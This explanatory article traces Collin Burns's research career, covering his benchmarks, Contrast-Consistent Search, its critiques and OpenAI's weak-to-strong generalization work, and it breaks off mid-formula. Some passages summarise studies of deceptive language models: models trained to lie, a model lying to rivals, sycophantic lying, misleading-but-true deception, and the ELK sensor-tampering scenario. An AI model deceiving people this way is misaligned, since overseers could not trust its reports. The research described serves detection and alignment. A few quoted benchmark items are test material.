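# Collin Burns: research career from UC Berkeley to OpenAI, Anthropic and a US government appointment

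## Who is Collin Burns, and what did he work on first?

Collin Burns is a machine-learning researcher whose main papers address two questions: how to find out what a language model represents as true without asking people for the answers, and how well a strong model learns from a supervisor weaker than itself. He published on the first at the University of California, Berkeley, and on the second at OpenAI. In outline, his career runs:

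- 2019–2020: Columbia University, the address on his first papers
- 2021: UC Berkeley, where he began a PhD in computer science
- 2023: OpenAI, on the superalignment team, a group for aligning AI systems more capable than people
- December 2024: Anthropic, as a member of technical staff
- April 2026: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests advanced AI models, for a few days

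The Anthropic date comes from Burns's LinkedIn profile, as cited in MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. Accounts of the government post differ. According to Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), a summary of a Washington Post story, Burns started on a Monday and left that Thursday. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the department chose someone else while Burns was still onboarding.

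### Some terms

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text. They may then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular purpose. These examples often have labels, which are answers that a person or another source has supplied as correct. The network computes long lists of numbers, called activations, between its input and output. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property of the text from these activations, such as whether a film review is favourable.

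Alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what their developers and users intend. In the usual methods, people write labels or rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards what they approved. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. But a rater checking a very long program, or a proof too advanced for them, may approve an answer that only looks right, and training then rewards the model for producing answers like it. Burns's later work starts from this difficulty, though his earliest papers have little to do with it.

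### Columbia and the first papers

In 2015, as a high school student in Pennsylvania, Burns set the official world record for a single Rubik's Cube solve, 5.25 seconds, according to Business Insider's *A high schooler just beat the world record*. His first research papers, from 2019 and 2020, list a Columbia University address. They do not mention a degree, but he was probably an undergraduate there, since he was in high school in 2015 and began a doctorate in 2021.

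Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2019), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, took up a practical worry about explanations of model predictions. Suppose a model recommends a cancer treatment from a tumour's genetic data, and an explanation method lists the genes that mattered. If some of those genes played no part, the doctor may distrust a sound model or, worse, trust a bad one. The paper treats each claim that a feature mattered as a hypothesis to test. Take an input and pick out one feature, or a group of them. Replace it with a plausible substitute that carries no special information, drawn from a second model that sees only the rest of the input. Run the original model again, and repeat $K$ times. If $t$ is the score on the real input and $\tilde t^{(k)}$ the score on the $k$-th substitute, the p-value is

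$$\hat p = \frac{1}{K+1}\Big(1 + \#\{k : \tilde t^{(k)} \ge t\}\Big),$$

which is small when the real feature moves the output further than the substitutes do.

Testing a thousand irrelevant features at a 5% threshold would yield about fifty false discoveries by luck. The method therefore applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction that limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported features that did not matter. Since thousands of model runs per feature take too much computation for images or text, the paper adds a faster test with one substitute per feature. An irrelevant feature's change in score is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of large negative changes gives an estimate of how many large positive ones are due to luck. The test raises its threshold until that estimate is an acceptably small share of the large positive changes.

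The strict guarantee for the fast test holds only when the features are independent, and pixels and words are not. In simulations, the error rate also stayed under control in some cases without independence. In one photograph of two impala, LIME, a popular explanation method, selected the animal on the left, while the fast test selected the one on the right. Replacing the right animal sharply lowered the model's confidence in "impala", while replacing the left one barely changed it. The approach depends on the second model, because its substitutes define what an uninformative feature looks like.

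The next paper was pure theory. Andoni, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Streaming Complexity of SVMs*, studied support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes of points with a flat boundary. Training one means choosing a direction $\theta$ and an offset $b$ to minimise

$$F_\lambda(\theta,b)=\frac{\lambda}{2}\|(\theta,b)\|^2+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \max\{0,\,1-y_i(\theta^T x_i+b)\},$$

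where $y_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ according to the class of point $x_i$. The sum penalises points on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on keeping $\theta$ and $b$ small. The paper asks how much memory an algorithm needs if the data go past once and it may keep only a summary. The standard method gets within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum by storing about $1/(\lambda\varepsilon)$ random points.

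In one and two dimensions a summary can be substantially smaller. For points on a line, it is enough to sort them into about $2/\sqrt\varepsilon$ groups, each at most $\sqrt\varepsilon$ wide and holding at most a $\sqrt\varepsilon$ share of the points. Any query then cuts through a single group, so the average error is at most $\sqrt\varepsilon\times\sqrt\varepsilon=\varepsilon$. The paper also proves lower bounds on memory, some of which are below what the best known algorithms use. Its five authors are listed alphabetically, as is customary in theoretical computer science, so Burns's second place doesn't indicate how much he contributed.

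### MMLU, MATH and three other benchmarks

In 2020, while still listed at Columbia, Burns began publishing with Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, and Jacob Steinhardt, a professor there. They and a changing group of co-authors built benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers that researchers can use to compare models.

Existing tests were becoming too easy for language models. Models scored near human level on SuperGLUE, a collection of language tasks published in 2019 to replace an easier one, about a year after its release. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) responded in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* with a test of knowledge that people study for years to learn. The test, which became known as MMLU, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, with at least 100 test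 questions in each. Graduate and undergraduate students gathered them by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing examination and for the GRE, a graduate admissions test. In one high school mathematics question, 4 daps equal 7 yaps and 5 yaps equal 3 baps, and the test-taker must work out how many daps equal 42 baps. (The answer is 40, because 42 baps equal 70 yaps.) In a professional medicine question, a patient has low blood calcium after thyroid surgery, and the test-taker must identify which damaged vessel explains it.

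The researchers gave each model questions with four options and counted the letter it rated most probable, A, B, C or D, as its answer. They tested models "zero-shot", with only the question, and "few-shot", with up to five solved examples from the same subject before it. Random guessing would score 25%. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, scored 37.7% zero-shot and 43.9% few-shot, while its smaller versions, with up to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), did no better than chance. UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on other question-answering data, had the highest score, 48.9%. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%. The researchers estimated expert accuracy at about 89.8%, using the 95th percentile of real test-takers where such data existed and educated guesses elsewhere.

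GPT-3's scores varied widely by subject. It scored 69% on US foreign policy but 26% on college chemistry, and it did badly on most subjects that require calculation. It could state the order of operations and still give 3 as the answer to $(1+1)\times 2$. Its confidence was also a poor guide to its accuracy, with gaps of up to 24 percentage points in some subjects.

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) tested language models in their weakest area, mathematics. MATH consists of 12,500 problems from American high school competitions such as the AMC and AIME, with 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing, across seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. In a typical problem, Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the model must work out how many different pairs he can choose. Two yellows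 make one pair and two different colours make six, so the answer is 7. Every problem comes with a worked solution. The model has to produce the final answer itself rather than pick from a list, and a program compares it with the correct one, treating different notations for the same value, such as 0.5 and 1/2, as equal.

When the benchmark launched, models' accuracy ranged from 3.0% to 6.9%. Size helped little. A GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters and extra training on mathematics exercises scored highest, ahead of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times larger that had seen only a few examples. Six university students each tried 20 problems, with an hour and no calculator. One who disliked mathematics got 8 right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18. Asking models to write out a solution before answering lowered their accuracy, whereas it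 raises the accuracy of later models.

Hendrycks and colleagues extrapolated from these results that a model would need about $10^{35}$ parameters to reach 40%, and concluded that progress would require new algorithms. Their call for better methods has held up, but scores rose much sooner than the extrapolation suggested. In 2022 Google's Minerva, with 540 billion parameters, solved about half of the problems. It had been trained further on technical text, and each answer was chosen by majority vote over many written-out solutions.

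Neither benchmark separates the strongest models any longer, because in 2026 they answer more than nine in ten MMLU questions correctly, above the estimated accuracy of experts, and solve nearly all of MATH. Researchers have moved on to harder tests of mathematical ability. *CrowdMath* (2026), a dataset of discussions in which mathematicians work together on open problems, describes a shift from competition questions towards problems that come from research papers or that experts write to defeat the best models.

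Three more datasets date from the same period. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, which tests whether a model can predict ordinary moral judgements about everyday scenarios, such as that holding a lift door for a running man is polite. English speakers from the United States, Canada and Britain wrote and checked the examples, which deliberately avoid dilemmas.

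*Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) introduced APPS, a benchmark in which models write Python programs that are run against test cases. When APPS was released, the best model fully solved about 4% of the introductory problems and none at competition level.

*CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) tests how well a model can find the clauses in a commercial contract that a lawyer should review. Law students labelled the contracts after 70 to 100 hours of training each. When the best model was set to catch 80% of the relevant clauses, 44% of what it flagged was relevant.

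| Benchmark | First posted | Contents | Lead authors | Burns's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | August 2020 | Over 130,000 examples | Hendrycks and Burns, equally | 2nd of 7 |
| MMLU | September 2020 | 15,908 questions | Hendrycks | 2nd of 7 |
| MATH | March 2021 | 12,500 problems | Hendrycks | 2nd of 8 |
| CUAD | March 2021 | 510 contracts, 13,101 clauses | Hendrycks and Burns, equally | 2nd of 4 |
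| APPS | May 2021 | 10,000 problems | Hendrycks and Basart, equally | 7th of 11 |

Hendrycks is the first author of all five papers, so calling MMLU or MATH Burns's benchmark would be inaccurate. Burns includes both among four selected papers on his website, with the full author lists.

### Robustness, and the start of the doctorate

Burns's other 2021 paper, *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (Burns and Steinhardt, 2021), examined AdaBN, a popular remedy for a common failure in which an image classifier does well on pictures like its training data but badly on others, such as blurred ones. "Alignment" in the title refers to matching statistics, not to developers' intentions. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations using a mean and variance recorded during training. AdaBN recomputes the mean and variance from the new images,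 without labels or retraining.

On a standard set of photographs corrupted by noise, blur and similar damage, AdaBN raised accuracy from 38.1% to 46.9%. On ImageNetV2, a newly collected set of ordinary photographs, it lowered accuracy from 63.2% to 60.9%. When the researchers blacked out the borders of small test images, it lowered accuracy from 22.6% to 11.8%, because the black pixels distorted the average and threw off the scale of the rest of the image.

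A change in the mix of classes does similar harm. Suppose a classifier uses the sign of a value to separate two equally common classes, centred on $-2$ and $+2$ with variance 1. If seven eighths of the new data belong to the first class, the mean falls to $-3/2$. Shifting the data back to a mean of zero moves the centre of that class to $-1/2$, so the classifier mislabels about 31% of its members, up from 2%. In practice, leaving the last 16 of 37 normalisation layers unchanged largely avoided this problem, which fits the idea that early layers respond to edges and colours while late ones respond to what the object is. Burns and Steinhardt concluded that AdaBN helps mainly when the local texture of images changes, and doubted that adapting to unlabelled data was an effective way to improve robustness in general.

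That paper, from March 2021, lists a Berkeley address for Burns, though he had not yet started his doctorate; his position there at the time is undocumented. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, introduced him in its 2021 class of AI fellows as "an incoming PhD student in Computer Science at UC Berkeley" who wanted to make AI systems more trustworthy. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship* dates the award to April 2021 and lists five fellows, chosen from more than 397 applicants. Burns was in the second year of his PhD in January 2023, so he most likely started it in autumn 2021, about a year after his first papers with Hendrycks and Steinhardt.

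## Why did Burns turn to finding what models know without labels?

In his doctoral work at Berkeley, Burns moved from measuring how often models answer correctly to asking whether their answers reflect what they know. He gave his reasons in December 2022 and January 2023. A language model learns to predict text that people wrote, so it may repeat a common misconception because a person would probably write it. Further training on human ratings rewards answers that convince the raters. Either way, its answers follow human opinion, which is a poor guide on questions that people can't yet answer.

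Burns imagined a model that predicts news articles from their publication dates. If it became very good at predicting future articles, it would have to contain information about the world that no person had. Yet its output would still be a guess at what a journalist would write, and raters couldn't tell whether to reward a surprising claim. He thought making such a model honest would solve most of alignment. Every scenario that frightened him involved an AI system deceiving people, and people could ask an honest system whether it was about to do something dangerous. He also expected a model's activations to differ in some way when it lied, which would give researchers something to look for.

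### Burns's views on choosing research

Burns criticized both main kinds of alignment research. He thought theoretical work often rested on assumptions nobody could check, and that it prepared for the worst case when real neural networks often behave much better. Experiments gave researchers feedback, but only on models no more capable than people, so the results might not apply to later models. His main example of such experiments was training on human ratings.

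Burns wanted experiments on existing models whose results had a good chance of carrying over to more capable models, so he turned to methods that use no human labels. These methods treat questions that people can answer the same way as questions they can't, so success on the first kind is some evidence about the second. Burns saw a gap in this argument. Existing models might represent only what a person would say is true, while a far more capable model might also represent its own, different conclusion. The method would then have to tell the two apart, a problem that tests on existing models might not reveal.

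He also wanted more researchers to start new lines of work from first principles. Much of the field was working on ways for AI systems to help people supervise other AI systems. Burns thought these methods had a reasonable chance of success, but that it was too early for so many researchers to settle on them.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), had described a closely related problem a year earlier. It considers a model that predicts what a camera will show. If someone tampers with the camera, the predicted picture may look fine while something terrible happens out of view. The model may have predicted the tampering, since it affects the picture, but the picture doesn't show it. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training the model to report such facts.

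Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains why ordinary training doesn't solve the problem. Suppose people reward a model for correct answers to questions they can check. A model that tells the truth and a model that tells people what they already believe will give the same answers, so the rewards can't favour either one. The two models will differ only later, on questions where people are wrong.

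ARC was looking for a solution that would hold even in the worst case. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns and his colleagues instead treated the problem as one that researchers could make progress on by experimenting with existing models. Burns and Haotian Ye, of Peking University, contributed equally to the paper. The other authors were Steinhardt and Dan Klein, also at Berkeley.

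### How Contrast-Consistent Search works

The paper's method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), looks for a direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. It starts with yes-or-no questions without answers and turns each one, such as "Are cats mammals?", into a "contrast pair" of texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". One text must be true and the other false, but the data doesn't indicate which. CCS then runs the model on both texts and records the activations at the last word or word fragment.

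The two texts also end in different words, which has nothing to do with truth. To remove this difference, CCS subtracts the average activations of all the "yes" texts from those of each "yes" text, then does the same for the "no" texts. The remaining difference between the two texts in a pair should mostly depend on which one is true.

The last step is to fit a probe,

$$p(x)=\sigma\big(\theta^T\tilde\phi(x)+b\big),$$

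where $\tilde\phi(x)$ is the list of adjusted activations for text $x$, $\theta$ is the direction, $b$ is an offset, and $\sigma$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Researchers normally choose $\theta$ and $b$ to match known answers. CCS chooses them to minimise the average, over all the questions, of

$$\big[p(\text{yes})-(1-p(\text{no}))\big]^2+\min\{p(\text{yes}),\,p(\text{no})\}^2.$$

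The first term penalizes inconsistency. If "yes" has a 90% chance of being true, "no" should have a 10% chance, and the term grows as the sum of the two probabilities moves away from 1. The second term penalizes low confidence, and it is small when at least one of the two answers gets a probability near zero. Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "yes" and 0.2 to "no". The loss is $(0.9-0.8)^2+0.2^2=0.01+0.04=0.05$. A probe that gives 0.5 to everything is perfectly consistent, but the second term makes its loss 0.25. A probe that gives 0 to everything has a second term of 0 but a first term of 1, so its loss is 1.

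To answer a question, CCS averages $p(\text{yes})$ and $1-p(\text{no})$. In the example this gives $(0.9+0.8)/2=0.85$, which is above 0.5 and so counts as "yes".

However, the formula treats the two answers alike, so 0.2 for "yes" and 0.9 for "no" also gives a loss of 0.05. A probe that gives 1 to every true statement and 0 to every false one has a loss of zero, and so does one that does the reverse. CCS can therefore sort statements into two groups but can't identify which group is true. In their tests, Burns and colleagues tried both options and reported the higher accuracy. This uses the correct answers to make one choice per test, so CCS can't score below 50%, whereas a model's own answers can.

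The paper also describes a way to tell which group is true without labels. If two statements fall into different groups, one of them is false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement. Whichever group the joined statement falls into is the false one. The paper did not test this idea, but *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, by Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, later used it to make CCS fully unsupervised.

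### What the experiments found

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, which covered tasks such as judging whether a review is positive, identifying the topic of an article and choosing the likelier ending to a story. They took 1,000 examples from each dataset, except one that had only 500, and kept 40% for testing. They worded each task in about nine ways, since small changes in a prompt can change a model's answers.

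For comparison, the researchers measured each model's zero-shot accuracy. Some models lean towards one answer whatever the question, so they adjusted each model's threshold until it gave both answers equally often, which raised average accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%. They left one model, T0, out of the averages because its training included nine of the ten datasets. The other five scored as follows.

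| Model | Zero-shot, adjusted | CCS | Probe trained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Average | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

The paper's headline result is an average gain of four points. Huben (2022), in *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge*, called this too small. The gain was also uneven, since T5 gained almost 13 points and the average without it would be about two. CCS also closed only about a quarter of the gap between zero-shot accuracy and the accuracy of the probe trained on correct labels. But Burns mainly wanted to find out whether true statements could be sorted from false ones at all using only unlabelled activations. He had been unsure that they could, and beating zero-shot accuracy was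 secondary.

Other results support the paper more strongly. The accuracy of CCS varied less with the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points compared with 6.1 for zero-shot answers. A probe fitted only to Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% on the other tasks, so it had learned something that applies beyond reviews. The researchers also tested a version of DeBERTa whose outputs were not very informative in the format they chose. Those outputs gave the right sentiment for 71.6% of Amazon reviews, while CCS reached 93.7%.

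In the test closest to Burns's purpose, the researchers tried to mislead the models by putting a series of absurd answers before each question, including that telescopes work by eye beams and that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. They hoped that a model would imitate these and answer wrongly even if it "knew" better. Most models' accuracy barely changed, but UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

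This looks like the probe Burns wanted, one that stays accurate when the model's output does not, but there are two reasons for caution. Putting correct answers before the question had a similar effect on the models, so the prefix may have lowered accuracy just by being unusual. The good CCS result also came from the encoder, the part of UnifiedQA that processes the input text. With activations from the decoder, which generates the answer, CCS accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, about as much as the output's accuracy did.

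According to the paper, CCS also needs a model that can judge whether a statement is true and does so while reading it, and it is unclear when this happens. The researchers did not test CCS on a model that was lying, because they knew of no suitable experiment. Burns added that CCS sometimes did no better than guessing and seemed less reliable on autoregressive models, such as GPT models, which predict each word from the words before it.

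Burns and colleagues had used data in which each answer was correct equally often. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* later showed that CCS can also fail without this balance, which people can't ensure when they don't know the answers. The averaging step is a likely cause. Suppose true statements score $+1$ along some direction and false ones $-1$, and that "yes" is correct for nine questions in ten. The average "yes" score is then 0.8, so after subtraction a true "yes" scores only 0.2. The matching "no" scores $-0.2$, so the gap between them shrinks from 2 to 0.4.

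### Which part of the method does the work?

Burns and colleagues argued that CCS works because truth has a special structure that few other features share. A statement and its negation can't both be true, and the loss rewards a probe for respecting this. But the paper also tried a simpler method without this loss. It took the difference between the two sets of activations in each pair and used principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique, to find the direction in which these differences vary most. This averaged 70.1%, against 71.2% for CCS. (Burns had in fact begun with a version based on PCA, and developed CCS from it.)

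Scott Emmons, a researcher whom Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, cite on this point, concluded that the contrast pairs do most of the work. Once a researcher has built pairs that differ mainly in truth, almost any method will find the difference. Emmons also showed that PCA is less different from CCS than it seems. If $u$ and $v$ are the scores of the "yes" and "no" texts along some direction, each with an average of zero, PCA looks for the direction with the largest

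$$\operatorname{Var}(u-v)=E[u^2]+E[v^2]-2E[uv].$$

The first two terms are large when scores are far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term adds to the total when $u$ and $v$ have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. The similar results therefore show only that CCS needs no special loss to benefit from consistency, not that consistency is useless.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested the two terms of the CCS loss separately on Llama-2-7b, a language model from Meta. On five datasets where CCS did well, the confidence term alone gave 81% to 100% accuracy, while the consistency term alone gave 60% to 70%. They attribute the gap to directions in which the activations hardly vary. Along such a direction, a probe gives every statement a probability near 0.5, so any two probabilities add up to about 1, which satisfies the consistency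 term. The confidence term keeps the probe away from these directions.

They argue that researchers should look for a direction along which the two members of a pair cancel out even though the activations vary a lot. This means $\|\theta^T(X^++X^-)\|$ should be small relative to $\|\theta^TX\|$, where $X^+$ and $X^-$ hold the "yes" and "no" activations and $X$ holds both. Standard algebra finds this direction exactly, with about the same accuracy as CCS. It also avoids the random starting direction that CCS uses, which on some datasets changed accuracy by ten points or more from one start to another.

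### Other features that fit

Farquhar and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, made the more serious objection that the loss doesn't single out truth at all. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as having an even number of letters, let $h$ be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if not. A probe with $p(\text{yes})=h$ and $p(\text{no})=1-h$ has zero loss, the same as a perfect probe for truth, because the two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0.

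The proof shows only that such probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to count letters, and even if one can, training may never find it. So the researchers tested what CCS finds in practice, mainly with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of their film-review prompts and "Shed" to the rest. CCS's accuracy at identifying positive reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing. In many runs, it instead separated the "Banana" reviews from the "Shed" reviews perfectly.

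A second experiment used a feature more common in real data, a stated opinion. Each prompt said whether a character called Alice thought the review was positive, and CCS predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A probe trained on correct labels still predicted the sentiment, so the activations did contain that information. Farquhar and colleagues note that the CCS probe may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end of the prompt matched the one earlier in it, so the result does not prove that the probe detected Alice's beliefs.

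A third experiment makes that explanation less likely, because Alice's opinion never appeared in the text to be classified. Alice sorted texts by topic, and the examples in the prompt showed that she always gave the wrong answer when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, nearly half of the CCS runs gave the answer Alice would have given, but did well on other topics. PCA mostly gave the correct topic here.

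Burns, whom Farquhar and colleagues thank for comments on drafts, had already proposed an answer to this kind of problem. He expected a model to represent only a few "truth-like" features at a time, such as what is true and what a person would say is true. It would be unlikely to work out what Bill Gates would think of a statement unless the prompt mentioned him. Researchers could therefore list the candidates and use further tests to choose between them. For example, on a question too hard for any person, "what a person would say" should come out near 50%, while the model's own conclusion should be confident. Burns put the chance at about 75% to 80% that a model far more capable than people would represent truth in a usable way, or that developers could easily make it do so.

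Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. To predict text from the internet, a model benefits from tracking what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. Their experiments don't settle how many such features a model tracks when nobody prompts it to. But Burns's exception for prompts that mention someone's view is a wide one, because ordinary text is full of people's opinions. (He returned to labelling without people in 2025 with Internal Coherence Maximization, in which a model searches for labels that fit together.)

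Levinstein and Herrmann tested CCS and a probe trained on labels in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), and found that both "fail to generalize in very basic ways". They also argue that even if models have beliefs, consistency can't be enough to identify them. Burns cared mainly about whether people could safely act on models' answers, and did not claim that models have beliefs in any deep sense.

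### Truth probes in 2026

Most later probes learn from labelled examples, so it is clear which group is true. But, like CCS, they often have the problem that several features fit the training data equally well. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and tested whether eight earlier probes would flag the false answers. Many did not, especially when the true and false answers followed the same instruction to play the character.

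The researchers then looked for what the probes were detecting instead. In one test, the prompt asked for $7+6$ in square brackets, and the probe had to compare "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows the instruction. In another test, the true answer conflicted with the character's beliefs, and in a third, it conflicted with the more likely answer. Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests. A new probe trained on elementary facts, including answers that conflicted with instructions, passed all three. This is an improvement, but it relies on facts people can check, and Burns wanted a method for questions they can't.

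*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes how such a mix-up can reverse a probe's results. In its experiments, a model answers allies truthfully and rivals falsely. If a researcher trains a probe only on conversations with allies, the true answer is always the answer the model is supposed to give, so the probe may learn either one. With rivals, the two are opposites. The results use AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true case above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing. On deceptive conversations, probes trained only on allies scored near zero at the model's final layer, while probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000. The model still contained the information about truth, but the ally-only probes had learned to track something else.

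Probes can generalize widely and still miss particular kinds of lie. The probes in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) worked across five basic types of truth and most tests of honesty, but scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying, one of them sycophantic lying, in which a model goes along with a user's mistaken view. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, finds that some models can reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false, so a probe for falsehood may miss the deception.

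Researchers now also have the kind of experiment that Burns and colleagues lacked in 2022. *Did you lie* reports tests of lie detectors on 13 models that its authors had trained to lie, and whose written reasoning gave evidence that they believed the opposite of what they said. Detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the models to lie, but every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on the models trained to lie.

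## What did Burns do on OpenAI's superalignment team?

Burns joined OpenAI in 2023. He was still in the second year of his doctorate in January, and by December he was the first-listed author of an OpenAI paper. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a talk he gave a few days before the paper came out, he said "We formed the Super Alignment team in July". This suggests he had joined by then, though "we" may just mean the company.

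Burns probably left Berkeley without finishing his PhD. When he and his co-author Pavel Izmailov presented the paper to an OpenAI audience (*Weak to Strong Generalization*, 2024), Burns's written biography said he "was a PhD student at Berkeley" before OpenAI, while Izmailov's gave the year he defended his thesis. The host said that Burns "did his PhD at Berkeley", but that may be a loose reading of the biography. Two years would also be very short for a doctorate, Burns's website mentions no degree, and there is no known dissertation.

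### The team and its plan

OpenAI announced the superalignment team on 5 July 2023. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of solving, within four years, the core technical problems of aligning AI systems much smarter than people. The company thought such systems could arrive within the decade and that existing alignment methods would fail on them. It promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by the time of the announcement.

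The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, make sure it was trustworthy, and then run it on a huge scale to work out how to align more capable systems. In an interview with Filan (2023), *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike described handing AI one kind of task at a time, such as running an experiment or suggesting the next one, until it did 99% or 99.9% of the work.

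People would be unable to check most of what such a system did, so the team needed a way to train it on tasks people couldn't judge. OpenAI named two approaches. One was scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems. The other was to study how models trained on tasks people can supervise generalize to tasks they can't. Burns, who had thought too many researchers were settling on the first approach, worked on the second.

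### A weak model as supervisor

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) presents the group's main results. OpenAI released the paper on 14 December 2023, and the International Conference on Machine Learning selected it for an oral presentation in 2024. Burns is the first of twelve authors, but the paper marks all of them except Leike and Sutskever as primary authors.

In 2023 nobody could test how well people would supervise a system more capable than themselves, because no such system existed. The paper instead studies an analogy, with a small model in place of the people and a large model in place of the superhuman system. The small model labels some examples, often wrongly, and the large model trains on those labels.

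The large model could learn to copy its supervisor, including its mistakes. But it may already have learned the task from its original training on text. For instance, a model that can write complicated code probably also represents whether the code does what the user asked. The labels would then only need to show it which task to do. Burns saw this as a continuation of his work on latent knowledge, telling the OpenAI audience that "we're just trying to make it honest." Unlike CCS, which used no labels, this approach uses unreliable ones.

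Each experiment involves three training runs:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Fine-tune a large model on the supervisor's labels. This is the strong student.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, an estimate of the best the large model can do.

The main measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling that the student closes:

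$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{weak}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{weak}}.$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is $10/20=0.5$. The PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor and 1 if it reaches the ceiling. A student that does better than its supervisor shows weak-to-strong generalization.

### How much of the gap did the students close?

Burns and his colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute differed by up to seven orders of magnitude. (By "GPT-2-level" they mean a small model from this family, not GPT-2 itself.) They tested three kinds of task:

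- **Language tasks:** yes-or-no questions from 22 standard datasets, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text.
- **Chess puzzles:** writing out the best move in a given position.
- **Reward modelling:** predicting which of two ChatGPT responses a person preferred. Developers use a model trained for this to score responses when they train a chatbot on human ratings.

Students did better than their supervisors in nearly every case, but the size of the gain varied a great deal.

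| Task | PGR from plain fine-tuning on weak labels | Best method found |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Above 0.2, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | Confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 for some small gaps | Bootstrapping |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on the conversations |

PGR rose with the size of the student on language tasks but fell on chess. That drop is a bad sign for supervising models much more capable than the supervisor. Reward modelling, the task closest to how developers align chatbots, had the worst results. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human ratings would probably work poorly for superhuman models.

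### Learning the task without the mistakes

With unlimited data and training, a student that fitted its supervisor's labels perfectly would copy every error and have a PGR of 0. In the experiments, students began to copy errors when the gap between the models was large. Their accuracy often rose and then fell, even before they had seen all the training data once. On language tasks, stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised PGR by 0.15, but identifying the peak requires the correct labels.

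The auxiliary confidence loss is a way to reduce this copying. Let $w$ be the supervisor's probability that the answer is "yes". Plain fine-tuning pushes the student's probability towards $w$. The confidence loss instead pushes it towards

$$(1-\alpha)\,w+\alpha\,\hat f,$$

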